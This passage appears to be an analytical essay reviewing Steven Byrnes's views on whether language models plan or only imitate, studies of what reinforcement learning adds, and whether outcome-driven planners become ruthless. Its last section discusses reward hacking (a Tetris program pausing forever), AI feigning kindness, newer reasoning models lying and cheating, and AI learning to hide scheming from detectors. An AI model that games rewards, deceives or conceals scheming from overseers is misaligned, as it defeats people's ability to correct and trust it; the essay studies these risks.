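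The experiments on Gemma's preference direction and the confidence direction don't show a model combining prediction with evaluation, by predicting the results of several actions and then scoring those results. The preference direction scores tasks already in the prompt, and the confidence direction scores an answer the model has already written. Zhou and Ackerman's competition came closer to requiring this combination, because a model had to connect better writing with a better chance of winning, and winning with an outcome it ranked highly. The models may have lacked a preference strong enough to matter, or they may have had one and never applied it to the predicted result.

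## Could imitating people make planning unnecessary?

Language models are very capable, even though nobody has yet shown one choosing an action by predicting and scoring the outcomes of several. Perhaps they don't need to plan because they copy people who planned. Steven Byrnes accepts this explanation for current models, but he doesn't think copying can take an AI far beyond what people already know.

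### Competence from copying

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes asks why an AI that is carrying out a skilful plan produces the words it does. For a current language model, he thinks 99% of the answer is that a person would write those words in similar circumstances, and the other 1% is the training that follows pretraining.

Pretraining copies people in an unusually direct way, because it turns an observation (the next letter was "a") into a behaviour (output "a" in that context). People can't do this, because hearing a word teaches a child what to expect to hear, but saying it requires the brain to send commands to the larynx. Byrnes argues that people imitate only because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does. If he is right, human imitation depends on an evaluator, while a network can learn to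 imitate without one.

Byrnes explains the 99% with an example he calls "somewhat-made-up", in which a model has to produce a difficult proof. The last column of this table converts his probabilities into bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10^-50 | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 bits |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 bits |
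| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 bits |

Even with the invented numbers, pretraining provides 95% of the bits, not quite 99%. Counting in bits also overstates pretraining's contribution. A network that picks tokens at random from 50,000 has about a 10^-50 chance of getting eleven right, so most of the 156 bits could reflect only learning to write fluent text. The last two stages add only 8 bits, but they raise the success rate from almost zero to nearly a third.

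Byrnes also argues that the later stages change the parameters much less than pretraining does. He thinks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses most of its computation to generate attempts and relatively little to update the network. He acknowledges that this may change as developers use more of this kind of training. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought the growing share of reinforcement learning should already make Byrnes less certain.

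### The sealed box

Humans have had much the same brains for 30,000 years. In that time they invented writing, mathematics and industry without anyone supplying them with training data. Byrnes asks whether language models could do something comparable. If millions of them were sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would they build new sciences on top of other new sciences?

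Byrnes considers two places where the models could keep what they discover. One is the context, the text a model can read as it works. He doubts this would be enough, and in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* he proposes an experiment to show why. Developers would train a model on data from which they had removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, one first has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. The model has only a fixed number of layers to build up these ideas, and it has to start again for each token. A student can spend weeks on the same books, and her brain changes as she learns, so sentences that were once gibberish start to make sense.

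One commenter replied that the model could write explanations that its own early layers could absorb quickly. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing good ones and for noticing when one hadn't worked. Byrnes answered that these would just be another textbook, and that no textbook can explain eigenvectors in one pass to a network that has never seen linear algebra. The commenter agreed that current models would fail but thought a future one might succeed, though perhaps very inefficiently. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment.

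The other place is the parameters. The models would then have to keep training on their own discoveries, and Byrnes expects errors to pile up unless discoveries are kept or discarded based on their outcomes. He adds that these discoveries would eventually make up almost everything the models had learned. The influence of the original human text would fade, and the rule for selecting discoveries would determine what the models became.

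Some people in the industry expect continual learning, or learning after deployment, to be easier than this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it may be less difficult than it seems, and reports that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects better notes and longer contexts to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. But remembering useful information about a software project is a much lower standard than producing centuries of new science. Even a full solution would not refute Byrnes if it worked by selecting what to learn based on results.

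Even if he is right about that, the evaluator in the box doesn't have to be inside the models. If a model designs a bridge that collapses in the virtual world, the collapse rules out the design. As with other trial and error, the models need predictors of their own only if they must reject some ideas before testing them. They probably must in most sciences, because there are far more possible experiments than anyone could run.

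### Would a good enough imitator invent things?

People in the box would invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too. A commenter argued from this that Byrnes had blamed imitation for a failure to imitate. The commenter also suggested that people who forgot everything after an hour might still invent almost anything if they took obsessive notes. Byrnes thought this was obviously false. He imagined a series of workers from before linear algebra existed, each with an hour and the previous workers' notes. None would have time to understand the existing ideas well enough to add to them.

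Byrnes's main reply is that language models can copy what people know but not how people come to know it. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. If it trained on the diaries of 1,000 students of the subject, it would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes. He doesn't think it would learn a general way to make sense of new subjects that it could use to create a new field. This is a prediction about current training methods and doesn't follow from the definition of imitation.

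Even if a better imitator learned that method, this wouldn't show that planning is unnecessary. Human inventors imagine what their ideas would lead to and drop the ones that look bad. An AI that reproduced human invention in unfamiliar fields would have to do something with the same effect, so it would probably have learned to plan by imitating people who plan.

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that reads "8633" has to factor it to predict what comes next. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper means predicting how an experiment turned out, which the researchers themselves may not have been able to do. And a writer can spend an hour on a few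 lines of verse, while the model gets one pass through its layers for each token. Training therefore continues to reward better prediction well past the abilities of the people who wrote the text.

Commenters on the post mostly accepted that conclusion, but some disputed how much it shows. A network of limited size won't necessarily acquire superhuman ability just because its training task rewards it. One commenter noted that the title makes a claim about the models themselves, while the argument covers only the task that trains them. The network may perform that task with any mixture of planning, stored answers and rules of thumb.

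Still, imitation can involve planning, because sometimes the best way to predict what a planner will write is to work out the plan. A person can predict somebody else's plan without acting on it, but a language model's prediction is its output. A procedure it learned in training for predicting planners therefore also produces its own behaviour.

Tom Cunningham's *Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* holds that models succeed only at tasks similar to those in their training data, which leaves much less room for invention. The theory does allow a model to handle a rare task by splitting it into common ones. For example, few texts ask for both the product of 132 and 832 and the capital of Bolivia, but each question is ordinary on its own. Cunningham uses this to explain why models fail more often at long tasks. If 1% of subtasks are rare, a job with 10 subtasks has a 90% chance of having no rare ones,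 while a job with 200 has only a 13% chance.

A 1% rate of ordinary mistakes would produce the same numbers, so a test of the theory needs a measure of rarity that doesn't depend on whether models succeed. The question in the Bolivia example is also easy to split because it states both parts. A new research problem can be split in many ways, most of which won't help solve it. Choosing a good split may require predicting how each would turn out.

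### What does reinforcement learning add?

If nearly all of a model's competence comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning should mostly make it better at choosing among things it can already do. Byrnes cites three works from 2025 to support this view.

The most thorough study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the models without that training caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model (a model fresh from pretraining) solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128.

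For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 80% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average chance of solving a problem in a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that a base model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one of the model's solutions was sound. They also found that models could solve more problems after learning from a stronger model's solutions, which is a form of imitation. So in these experiments imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, taught models new ways of reasoning.

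In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du skipped the extra training and changed how they drew answers from the base model. Their method raises the probability of each complete solution to a power such as 4 and rescales, which favours likely solutions rather than likely tokens one at a time. Suppose the model starts with step A 40% of the time and step B 60% of the time. A leads to a single solution, while B leads to six, each with an overall probability of 10%. Raising the probabilities of the first steps to the fourth power and rescaling makes the model choose B 84% of the time, whereas doing the same for whole solutions makes it choose A 98% of the time.

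A program can't list every possible solution, so it repeatedly cuts a draft off at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version. Karan and Du report that this method solved as many problems on the first try as reinforcement learning did, and sometimes more. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, improves the method by cutting drafts off where the model is most uncertain about the next token.

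These results support Byrnes's view of where the ability comes from. But the program searches through whole solutions and scores them with the model's own probabilities. It replaces extra training with an explicit search and an evaluator, so its success is not evidence that the model can succeed without search or evaluation.

The method also doesn't work everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on a 4-billion-parameter base model with problems from a difficult school competition. On 90 problems it solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly less than the 11.1% solved by always choosing the likeliest token. On 30 newer problems it solved 13.8%, against 13.3% for the likeliest token. Across both sets, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

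The third work, by Venhoff and colleagues, is *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They let a base model write the text and used signals from a model trained to reason at length to decide when to switch on particular kinds of reasoning. They measured how much of the trained model's performance this combination recovered. The title fits Byrnes's view, but the findings depend on the type of training. Models trained by reinforcement learning and models trained to copy another model's solutions had learned fundamentally different things.

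Later studies found more signs of new ability. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some from a separate test set. A larger number became unsolvable, which hid the gains in the overall score. When the researchers restricted training to the hardest group of problems, the model's score over 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Even so, 256 failures don't prove that a base model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

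*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training also has trouble with the hardest problems. If every answer in a group is wrong, every answer earns the average score, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts and writes 16 answers per group will produce a correct answer in about one of every 62,500 groups. The paper's remedy is a curriculum, which, according to its title, takes models beyond the base model.

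*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving simple steps and combining them. Suppose a solution needs 100 correct steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. Its chance of producing the whole solution is 10^-100. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 99%, that chance rises to about 37%. The trained model uses no new steps, but the base model would almost never have produced the whole solution by ordinary sampling.

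This example bears on a test that Byrnes proposed. He said that he might be confused if reinforcement learning led to results with a probability of around 10^-100 under the base model, even with the cleverest sampling. The sampling condition excludes results like the one in this example, because a program that checked each step could get all 100 right from the base model in about 1,000 tries.

Surveys of this research don't find a general answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the results depend on the base model, the task and the length of training. Yue and colleagues had called for longer training and for tasks that involve many turns of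 interaction with an environment. Their findings show that some 2025 methods mostly sharpened existing abilities, but can't establish that outcome-based training always will.

### Open problems as a test

Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. In a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he stopped using that word because even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now claims that models will never match the human brain in certain respects, above all on problems far from their training data. He admitted that, if forced to guess, he would not have predicted their current abilities. Liron replied that novelty no longer seems like much of a barrier, because the models can already program almost anything.

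Open problems in mathematics are a better test than programming because their solutions can't be in the training data. Answers are also easier to check if the model writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. This check shows that the proof is valid for the statement as written in Lean, but people still have to judge whether that statement expresses the intended theorem and whether the result is new and interesting.

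If a model solves an open problem and the proof passes these checks, the result is evidence against any theory that models can only repeat solutions they have seen. Cunningham's theory could still hold if the proof combines familiar techniques, but only on a very loose reading of "sufficiently similar". Byrnes's limit is harder to test this way. He has said that mathematicians seem to agree that language models haven't produced useful new conceptual frameworks, and a model can prove a theorem about existing concepts without inventing new ones. The box also requires AIs to choose their own questions and build on their own answers for centuries.

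A new proof alone doesn't show how much of the achievement comes from imitation. Mathematics is unusually well suited to selection by outcomes, because the proof checker Lean can both supply the reward in training and reject bad proofs while a model works. To separate the effects of imitation and outcome-based training, researchers would have to give the same problems to the model's base version, with the same computation and proof checker. If the base version did nearly as well, imitation plus an outside search would be enough. If it failed completely, outcome-based training would account for much more of the achievement than Byrnes thinks.

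### Does planning lead to ruthlessness?

Byrnes expects an AI that gets its abilities from outcome-directed search to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He means that it would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its goals, and wouldn't care whether people lived or died. An AI with an evaluator isn't necessarily ruthless, because the evaluator could give a high score to keeping promises. His argument depends on where the evaluator comes from and how a powerful search uses it.

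A search will use any method that scores well. If the objective is for a person to be happy, the plan with the highest score may be to drug them. Byrnes says that researchers who worked with such systems in the 2010s saw this kind of result constantly. One program meant to play Tetris paused the game forever so that it couldn't lose.

Rewards for good behaviour may not help, because an AI that is kind earns the same reward as one that acts kindly only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Suppose that after pretraining, 40% of a model's tendencies are reliably nice, 4% are nice only while it suits them, and the rest are grumpy or incoherent. Training on human approval could remove the rest and leave 91% and 9%, which is still a ratio of ten to one. Byrnes thinks the ratio is good in current models because most kindness in human writing is real. He expects training on checkable tasks to make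 it worse, since such training rewards success by whatever means, and partly because users report that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. Some of that behaviour came from faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating, and he assumes developers will fix those tasks.

People are an obvious counterexample, since they plan and most of them aren't ruthless, and Byrnes agrees. He describes an elderly woman alone in a snowstorm with her dying daughter. Nobody will ever find out what she does, but he expects more than 90% of people in her place to comfort the daughter. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system, and says that nobody knows how to write an equivalent for an AI. So his claim is about planners whose designers haven't solved this problem, and he is working on a solution himself.

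This is a serious worry for an AI that learns without human text, as in the brain-like design that Byrnes studies, because its evaluator would have to come from the reward that programmers wrote. A language model could instead get its standards from people, along with its knowledge. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, the direction that ranked tasks followed the preferences of whatever character the model was playing, which suggests how this could happen. If reinforcement learning improves such a model's planning without changing those standards, the result could be a capable planner with fairly human goals.

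One of Byrnes's commenters thought this more likely than not, at least for AIs of roughly human ability. Developers could keep training the model's character as it learned, and the model might interpret new experiences in light of its existing values, as people do. Byrnes returns to the box and replies that, over enough new learning, the influence of human text fades and whatever selects for success takes over. This reply is strong for a model that learns without supervision for centuries, but much weaker for one that people retrain every few months.

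Another commenter argued that sincerity can be the better strategy, because someone who only pretends to care about their friends has to keep up two stories, and people are good at noticing the pretense. The commenter added that evolution worked under similar pressure and mostly produced people who do care. Byrnes replied that people easily keep two stories apart, as when they discuss a television character and then the actor. He also said that evolution shaped the brain's reward system, while AI developers usually write the reward function by hand. The commenter pointed out that developers can inspect an AI's internals, which nobody can do with a friend. Byrnes expects that developers would find scheming, and that training the AI against the detector would teach it to hide the scheming.

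Good standards can also fail under a powerful search. Suppose an evaluator estimates how honest each plan is, with random errors whose standard deviation is 1. If all the plans are equally honest, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 1.5 too high on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand about 3.2 too high. A commenter made this point in general terms, and noted that a search can also select bad plans because of ordinary errors, such as a flaw in the predictive model. Developers who want capable planners therefore have to reduce the problem anyway, though perhaps not enough to make the AI safe.

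Byrnes has named results that would count against his view. He would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no pretraining, and the model turned out not to be ruthless. He would "probably" be confused if a model trained until its written reasoning was unreadable in any language still behaved well. In both cases, human text could explain little or none of the good behaviour.
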